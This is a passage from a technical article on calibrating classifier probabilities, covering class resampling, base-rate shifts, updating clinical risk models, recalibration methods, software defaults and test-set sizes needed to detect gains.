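Andersen, Mehdizavareh and colleagues (2026), in *Tipping the Balance*, repeated the comparison on ten clinical datasets with more than 600,000 patients and several kinds of model, including XGBoost, CatBoost and other boosted trees. No form of balancing systematically improved the ranking of patients, and all of them worsened the typical Brier score. The table gives calibration intercepts for two boosted models, where negative values mean that predicted risks are too high.

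| Training data | XGBoost, undiagnosed diabetes (4.0% positive) | Gradient boosting, deaths in intensive care (4.6% positive) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | −0.20 | −0.05 |
| Undersampled | −3.42 | −3.16 |
| Oversampled | −3.27 | −0.91 |
| SMOTE | −1.81 | −0.36 |
| Value from the formula | −3.18 | −3.03 |

For XGBoost, oversampling raised the Brier score from 0.027 to 0.162. Predicting the base rate of 4% for everyone would have scored about 0.038.

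The formula fits undersampling well for both models, but it fits oversampling only for XGBoost. Overfitting probably explains the difference. Duplicating or weighting positives changes the final prediction only in leaves that contain both classes, because predictions in leaves with only positives approach 100% anyway. The predictions of a model that has memorised much of its training data therefore shift by less than log w, and subtracting the full constant would make them too low. The correction is exact for a model whose predicted probabilities minimise the weighted loss.

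The same reasoning casts doubt on a recommendation by Liu (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, to prefer class weights when calibration matters. In Liu's tests on five datasets, weights raised average ECE only from 0.052 to 0.058. On the dataset with 1.4% positives, balanced weights should have multiplied the odds by about 70, yet ECE rose only from 0.008 to 0.009. The models were random forests and boosted trees without a depth limit, which can isolate nearly every training case. For a well-regularised model, weights should do as much damage as oversampling. (The study is small, and some of its sample sizes are inconsistent.)

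Liu also applied the formula to boosted models trained with SMOTE, but ECE rose from 0.090 to 0.096. SMOTE's artificial cases change what positives look like as well as how common they are, so adjusting by a constant can't undo its effect. Isotonic regression on held-out cases lowered ECE to 0.026. Liu didn't recalibrate the models trained on the original data, so it isn't clear that using SMOTE and then recalibrating was better than not using SMOTE.

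*SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* (2026), a review, describes a 2025 simulation by Carriero and colleagues with several machine-learning algorithms. Models trained without balancing the classes were always at least as well calibrated as models trained on resampled data, and recalibration didn't always correct the calibration of the resampled models. None of the 76 papers the review examined used the Brier score, ECE or a reliability diagram to evaluate a method, which may explain why the problem has received little attention.

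### A changed base rate and a changed relation

A model can also lose its calibration because the world changes after training. The simplest case is a change in how common the outcome is, while positives and negatives each look the same as before. The arithmetic is then the same as for resampling:

new logit = old logit + logit(new base rate) − logit(old base rate).

If the share of patients with a disease rises from 10% to 20%, a prediction of 30% should become 49%. A developer who knows the new base rate from another source, such as a disease register, can make this correction without labelled cases.

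The base rate can also change because the mix of patients does, and the formula can then make predictions worse. Suppose a new hospital has 80% of its patients from group A in the earlier example and 20% from group B. The base rate rises from 30% to 36%. A model that predicts 40% for group A and 20% for group B is still right, since each group's risk is the same as before. Applying the formula would wrongly raise its predictions to 47% and 25%. The model that gave everyone 30% is now six points too low on average. Calibration within groups therefore gives some protection against a changing mix.

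The relation between inputs and outcome may also change, for example when a new treatment lowers the risk for some patients. No formula based on the base rate can correct the predictions for this change, and detecting it requires new labelled cases.

For image classifiers, Ovadia and colleagues reported in 2019 that a temperature fitted to ordinary images still worked when the images changed slightly, but that averaging several networks worked better as the changes grew. Once fitted, a temperature doesn't adjust to new data. For example, it might make a network's confidence match its 90% accuracy on ordinary images. If accuracy then falls to 70% on blurred images while confidence falls only to 80%, the network is overconfident by ten points.

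The correction can still help if the network was already overconfident, but it can do harm if the network was underconfident, as Hekler and colleagues found for EVA in 2025. The problem remained open when *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025) compared ten recalibration methods under more natural changes in the images.

### Updating clinical risk models with few new cases

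Medical researchers have long had to adapt risk models to new hospitals and later years. They usually choose between three updates. The smallest only adds the same constant to every logit. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence* recommends this update when the outcome rate seems to differ in the new data. The second also multiplies the logits by a fitted slope, which makes it Platt scaling on logits. The third refits every coefficient on the new data.

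In *Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models*, Schnellinger, Yang and Kimmel (2021) compared these updates for a model that predicts death within a year of a lung transplant. They trained it on 2,853 patients from 2007 to 2009, of whom 17.8% died. Over the next six years, the death rate averaged 13.2%. They updated the model every quarter and tested each version on the next quarter's patients, about 456 people, of whom about 60 died.

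| Update | Fitted parameters | One quarter of data: Brier score, AUC | Eight quarters of data: Brier score, AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.118, 0.603 | 0.118, 0.603 |
| Constant only | 1 | 0.113, 0.605 | 0.113, 0.608 |
| Constant and slope | 2 | 0.113, 0.601 | 0.113, 0.607 |
| Full refit | 15 | 0.118, 0.570 | 0.113, 0.602 |

With one quarter's data, the full refit was no better than leaving the model alone, because the noise in 15 coefficients cancelled the benefit of current data. With eight quarters' data, it did as well as the simpler updates but no better. The results somewhat overstate how well all the updates would work in practice, because they relied on patients' one-year survival to update the model for the following quarter, before any hospital could have known those outcomes.

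In *Temporal maintenance of an adolescent suicide attempt screening score in national surveys*, Ma, Jia and Zhang (2026) varied the number of new cases directly. They fitted a penalised logistic regression to a 2015 survey of US high-school students and applied it to four later surveys. Its AUC, which measures only ranking, stayed between 0.852 and 0.860 throughout, but the model overestimated the average risk in three of the four.

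They also split each change in the outcome rate into a part due to different answers to the survey questions and a part due to a difference in how those answers relate to the outcome. In three surveys, one part raised the rate and the other lowered it. The outcome rate can therefore stay almost the same even when both the answers and their relation to the outcome have changed.

For each later survey, Ma and colleagues updated the model 50 times using between 250 and 4,000 labelled students. With 250 students, about 25 of whom would be positives, adding a constant beat the full refit in all 50 repetitions. Refitting raised the Brier score by about 0.005 and lowered the AUC by about 0.04, and changing the strength of the penalty didn't solve this. Estimating even a single constant takes a reasonable sample, though. Ma and colleagues called a model closely calibrated if its intercept was within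 0.10 of zero and its slope was between 0.90 and 1.10. The updated model met this standard in 76% to 88% of repetitions with 1,000 labels, and in 92% to 100% with 2,000.

In a simulation in *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment*, refitting also worked less well when new data were few. In many cases there were too few new patients to fit a model at all.

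A constant is enough only if the rest of the model still holds. According to *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, it is typically not enough when the original model came from a small sample, because such a model is probably overfitted and its logits are too extreme. Adding a slope can correct that. If individual inputs have gained or lost importance, neither a constant nor a slope is enough. Researchers may then have to re-estimate the effects of those inputs, which takes a larger sample of new cases, according to *Transparent reporting of multivariable prediction models developed or validated using clustered data*.

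## Should recalibration be a default step?

Researchers disagree about whether to recalibrate every model routinely. Some build the correction into training. Others would correct only models that fail a calibration test, or would rather use the data and effort to build a better model.

### Always, selectively or not at all

The case for always recalibrating comes from *Rethinking Early Stopping*, in which Berta and colleagues argue that training should aim only at refinement, since recalibration can remove calibration error afterwards. A developer who stops training on this basis has chosen the model for its loss after recalibration, so recalibrating is no longer optional.

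Temperature scaling needs no extra data, because the developer can reuse the validation cases used for early stopping. With 2,000 of them, fitting a temperature to an already calibrated model would raise log loss by only 0.00025 on average.

Manokhin recommends testing a model's calibration before correcting it. Among models that rank cases well, he calls the well-calibrated ones Eagles and the poorly calibrated ones Bulls, and his advice is to "Calibrate Bulls, not Eagles". CatBoost was an Eagle on 93% of his datasets. His evidence against recalibrating Eagles comes from an experiment in which recalibration also left fewer rows for training, so fitting a temperature to existing validation cases might still help.

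The third view is that people should work on improving the model or the data instead. Manokhin and Grønhaug raise this possibility, though they recommend deciding case by case. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) supports this view by comparing methods on the value of the decisions they produce. Isotonic regression improved that value more than any other recalibration method in the study, including more advanced ones, which suggests that recalibration can help only to a limited extent. Fine-tuning the model or stacking (training another model on top of it) improved it more than isotonic regression did, because both can separate cases that the original model treated alike. But stacked boosted trees took about ten million times as much computing time as isotonic regression.

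### What software does

Scikit-learn recalibrates a model only if the user applies its *CalibratedClassifierCV* class, which defaults to Platt scaling with five-fold cross-validation. Version 1.8 added temperature scaling as an option. The documentation advises against isotonic regression with far fewer than 1,000 calibration cases, because it tends to overfit. For very imbalanced data and a badly calibrated model, the documentation suggests Platt scaling, whose constant can shift all the predictions up or down.

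According to scikit-learn's current documentation, its Platt scaling now converts probabilities to logits before fitting, which avoids the distortion described earlier. But in May 2026, Berta and colleagues described scikit-learn as fitting the curve directly to probabilities, so a developer should check what the installed version does.

H2O, another machine-learning platform, has an option for Platt scaling that is off by default and requires a separate calibration set. Its documentation page, *calibrate_model*, states that log loss "will generally improve". The page's example model has only ten trees and a learning rate of 0.1, so its training probably stopped too early. Platt scaling moves its predictions further from 50%, from 51% to 71% in one case and from 8% to 6% in another, a correction that a well-tuned model might not need.

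Other products recalibrate more readily. AutoGluon, which trains and combines models automatically, fits a temperature on validation data by default if the task and the chosen metric suit it. According to *How do I calibrate my model?*, Kumo's service applies Platt scaling to all classification outputs. Ludwig, a framework for neural networks, leaves temperature scaling off unless the user asks for it, but its documentation recommends it as a default for models in production.

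### A procedure

A developer can settle the question for a particular model by treating "no correction" as one of the candidates.

1. Choose a proper scoring rule that suits the decision.
2. Remove known causes of miscalibration. If training used class weights, subtract log w from the logits. If boosting stopped too early or too late, retune it.
3. Use five-fold cross-validation to predict every training row with a copy of the model that never saw its label.
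4. Fit a function with few parameters to the logits of these out-of-fold predictions. Platt scaling on logits is a reasonable first choice. Temperature scaling has one parameter fewer, but Berta and colleagues note that imbalanced classes call for a constant as well.
5. Score the corrected and uncorrected predictions on the same cases, none of which helped to fit the model or the correction.
6. Keep the correction if the gain is clear. Otherwise use the identity map.

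Suppose a user acts whenever the predicted risk exceeds a threshold t, because a needless action incurs a loss of t and a missed case a loss of 1 − t. If the true risk is q but the model predicts p, the error adds |q − t| to the user's expected loss when the threshold lies between p and q, and nothing otherwise. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, the added loss is ½(p − q)², which is half the calibration error in the Brier score. Log loss weights each threshold by 1/(t(1 − t)), so it emphasises decisions at very low or very high risks. A user with a single known threshold should also compare the actual losses at that threshold.

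For the fourth step, a developer who has only probabilities can convert them back to logits. Berta and colleagues tested this in *CalArena* on image models with several classes, and the converted logits never gave significantly worse results than the original ones.

The developer can do the fifth step without a separate test set by fitting the correction to the out-of-fold predictions for four folds, scoring it on the fifth fold, and repeating this for each fold. A slight leak remains, because the models that predicted the four folds had trained on the fifth fold. The leak should matter little for a correction with two parameters, but a separate test set avoids it.

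The test cases should also resemble those the model will be used on. *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?* (2026) tested recalibration on models that predict ad clicks, using recent data to correct later predictions. Recalibration did harm in 14 to 17 of 48 settings, depending on the random seed. For a logistic regression, Platt scaling cut ECE from 0.0118 to 0.0078 in one later period but raised it from 0.0054 to 0.0112 in another. The harm arose because the calibration data no longer matched the data being predicted. Estimation noise can't explain it, since the calibration sets held at least 600,000 cases. If a model will predict future cases, the comparison should therefore use cases later than those used for fitting.

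### How large a test set the comparison needs

Suppose a model has a log loss of 0.412 on 5,000 test cases, and Platt scaling on logits lowers it to 0.409. To judge whether the gain of 0.003 is more than chance, the developer computes the difference in loss for each case:

difference = loss of the original prediction − loss of the corrected prediction.

If these differences have a standard deviation of 0.077, the standard error of their mean is 0.077/√5,000 = 0.0011. The 95% interval for the gain then runs from about 0.001 to 0.005, so the correction is worth keeping.

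Pairing the losses makes this precision possible. The individual losses might have a standard deviation of about 0.5, which would give each average a standard error of 0.007, more than twice the gain. But most of this variation comes from cases that are hard to predict with or without the correction, and it cancels when one loss is subtracted from the other for each case.

A short calculation gives the test size needed. Suppose the correction is right and moves a case's logit by δ. The difference in loss then depends on the outcome, with variance q(1 − q)δ², where q is the true probability. For small corrections, the expected gain is ½q(1 − q)δ². So if the average gain is K, the standard deviation of the differences is about √(2K). An 80% chance of detecting the gain at the usual 5% level requires

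n = 2K · (1.96 + 0.84)²/K² ≈ 15.7/K.

| True gain in log loss | Standard deviation of differences | Test cases for an 80% chance of detection | Chance of detection with 5,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.141 | 1,570 | Over 99% |
| 0.003 | 0.077 | 5,200 | 78% |
| 0.001 | 0.045 | 15,700 | 35% |
| 0.0001 | 0.014 | 157,000 | 7% |

A gain of 0.001 therefore takes almost 16,000 test cases to detect reliably. If the developer compared the two versions on separate test sets instead, each set would need nearly four million cases.

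By the earlier break-even formula, a two-parameter correction that could reduce loss by 0.001 needs about 1,000 calibration cases before its expected gain outweighs the harm from estimation noise. Detecting the benefit takes about sixteen times as many cases, so a developer who insists on a statistically significant gain will reject some useful corrections. Insisting on significance makes sense if the correction adds work or might fail on new data.

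When no test set is large enough, the calibration set can give a rough answer. Its log loss always falls after fitting, and this fall overstates the expected gain on new cases by about k/n, where k is the number of parameters and n the number of calibration cases. With two parameters and 2,000 cases, the log loss has to fall by more than 0.001 before the correction looks worthwhile. (This is the rule known as Akaike's information criterion.)

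The standard error reflects only the variation from the choice of test cases. Retraining the model with another random seed can also change the gain, and in the click-prediction study this was the larger source of uncertainty. Repeating the comparison with several seeds shows whether the gain persists across them.

### Why passing a test doesn't prove calibration

A non-significant result can mean that the model is calibrated or that the test set was too small. The earlier model, which predicts 20% for half the cases and 80% for the other half when the true rates are 25% and 75%, had a Z of 3.95 on 1,000 test cases. With 100 cases, Z would be about 1.25, and the model would pass by Manokhin's threshold of 1.96. Yet the correct temperature would lower log loss by 0.007, and a fitted temperature would be expected to lower it with more than about 70 calibration cases.

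Large test sets cause the opposite problem. If the predictions were off by half a percentage point, 100,000 cases would again give a Z of 3.95, but correcting the error would lower log loss by only 0.00008.

The interval for the gain is more informative than either verdict. If it runs from −0.0003 to 0.0007, this correction can't plausibly improve the score by more than 0.0007, and a developer who considers that negligible can skip it. If it runs from −0.01 to 0.02, the correction could still plausibly help or harm by much more than that. Even a narrow interval doesn't rule out miscalibration that the chosen function can't correct.

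### The intercept-and-slope test

Medical researchers often check calibration with a method that David Cox proposed in 1958. It fits a logistic regression to the test outcomes, with the model's logit as the only input:

logit of the observed risk = a + b · logit(p).

A calibrated model has intercept a = 0 and slope b = 1. A slope below 1 means the predictions are too extreme, and a slope above 1 means they are not extreme enough. If the slope is 1, a positive intercept means the predictions are too low. This is Platt scaling of the logits, fitted on the test set to diagnose the model rather than correct it.

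The statistic for testing both values at once is 2n times the fall in average log loss after fitting. If the model is calibrated, the statistic exceeds 5.99 about 5% of the time. For the twenty forecasts from the first section, it is about 1.3, so the test doesn't reject calibration. With ten times as many cases and the same frequencies, it would be about 13, and the test would reject calibration.

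The test can detect errors that Z does not. Z was zero when the same predictions of 20% and 80% were both five points too low. On those 1,000 cases, the intercept was 0.32, the slope was 1.02, and the test statistic was about 16.

But it can't detect errors that a straight line on the logit scale can't fix. For example, it would detect no error in the logistic regression on two overlapping classes, even though that model has an ECE of 0.12. Adding the squared logit as a second input can reveal some curved errors, and a reliability diagram can show others, including the staircase in that example.

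### Shrinking the correction

Instead of choosing between the fitted correction and the identity map, a developer can go part of the way:

new logit = old logit + s · (fitted logit − old logit).

Here s = 0 leaves the model unchanged and s = 1 applies the full correction. Let K be the log loss that the ideal correction would remove, and N = k/(2n) the loss that estimation noise adds. After shrinkage, the excess loss is about

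(1 − s)²K + s²N,

which is lowest at s = K/(K + N). If K and N are both 0.001, either extreme leaves an excess loss of 0.001, but going halfway leaves only 0.0005.

K is unknown, but the fall in log loss on the calibration set, G, averages about K + N, so a simple estimate of s is 1 − N/G, or zero if that is negative. With 1,000 calibration cases, two parameters and a fall of 0.004, s is 0.75. This estimate is noisy, so the real benefit is smaller than the formula implies. Penalising the slope's distance from 1 and the constant's distance from 0 has a similar effect.

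*Post-Hoc Tail Calibration of Probabilistic Predictions Above an Operational Threshold* (2026) used simulations to measure the effect of shrinking a recalibration correction. The forecasts were of continuous quantities rather than classes, but the problem is the same. When the original forecast was already right and there were only about five relevant calibration cases, the full correction raised calibration error by 0.261 and the shrunken one raised it by 0.0075. With about 200 cases, the full correction gave the largest improvement, so strong shrinkage can also waste useful data.

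More flexible corrections need different constraints. In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues improved a CatBoost model used as a recalibration function by limiting its trees to three levels and requiring its output to rise with the original prediction. Each change helped, and the two together worked best.

### Using every row for both fits

The third step is the core of cross-fitting, which uses every row for both training and calibration. The final model can be either one model trained on all the rows, with a single correction, or the average of the five separately corrected copies.

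Each of the five corrections uses only a fifth of the rows, so it is noisier than a single correction would be, but averaging removes much of the extra noise. Averaging can also leave the predictions slightly too close to 50% where the copies disagree. When positives are rare, some folds may contain none, and scikit-learn's user guide warns that every fold must contain both classes. If a class is missing from a copy's training data, that copy gives the class a probability of zero, which distorts the average.

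Averaging also complicates the comparison with the identity map. By default, scikit-learn's `CalibratedClassifierCV` replaces a single model with an average of five corrected copies. This average may beat the original model simply because it is an ensemble. Comparing it with the uncorrected average of the same five copies isolates the effect of recalibration.

*Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied cross-fitted Platt scaling to the logits of seven language models' reported probabilities to measure how much recalibration could help. The Brier score fell by 0.077 to 0.102 for the four models without additional training, but by only 0.001 to 0.007 for the three with it. Each correction on its own preserved the order of the cases, but the corrections differed between folds, which slightly changed the order of some cases.

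Cross-fitting adds computing time because the developer trains the model several times. The increase can be particularly large for pretrained models such as TabICL, which do most of their computation at prediction time. Manokhin and Grønhaug found that recalibration greatly increased the computation needed to train TabICL because the model had to make predictions for the calibration set.

### When a small error matters

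Small calibration errors matter most when a user multiplies the probability by an amount of money. For example, an advertiser might bid the probability of a click times the value of a click. If the model predicts 1.1% when the true rate is 1%, every bid is 10% too high. Yet correcting this would lower log loss by only 0.00005, and detecting the gain would take more than 300,000 test cases. So the developer should check the loss and also compare the total number of predicted clicks with the actual number.

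The same applies to rare and costly events. Suppose an inspection costs $2,000 and prevents a failure that would cost $1 million, so inspection pays if the risk exceeds 0.2%. If the model predicts 0.1% for machines whose true risk is 0.3%, the user skips the inspection and loses an extra $1,000 per machine on average. Correcting the prediction would improve the Brier score by only 0.000004, but log loss by 0.0013. Detecting this improvement would take about 17,000 such machines, of which only about 50 would fail.

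Calibration does not matter when the user needs only a ranking, such as the 100 patients at highest risk, because a strictly increasing correction leaves the list unchanged. It also does not matter when the user chooses a cut-off by testing different scores on held-out data, because such a correction would change the cut-off but not which cases fall above it.

Recalibration can change a ranking by expected value even when it preserves the order of the probabilities. If one customer has a predicted 10% chance of spending $100 and another a 50% chance of spending $18, the first is worth more ($10 against $9). If recalibration corrects the 10% to 5% and leaves the 50% unchanged, the first customer is worth only $5, so the company should contact the second one first.
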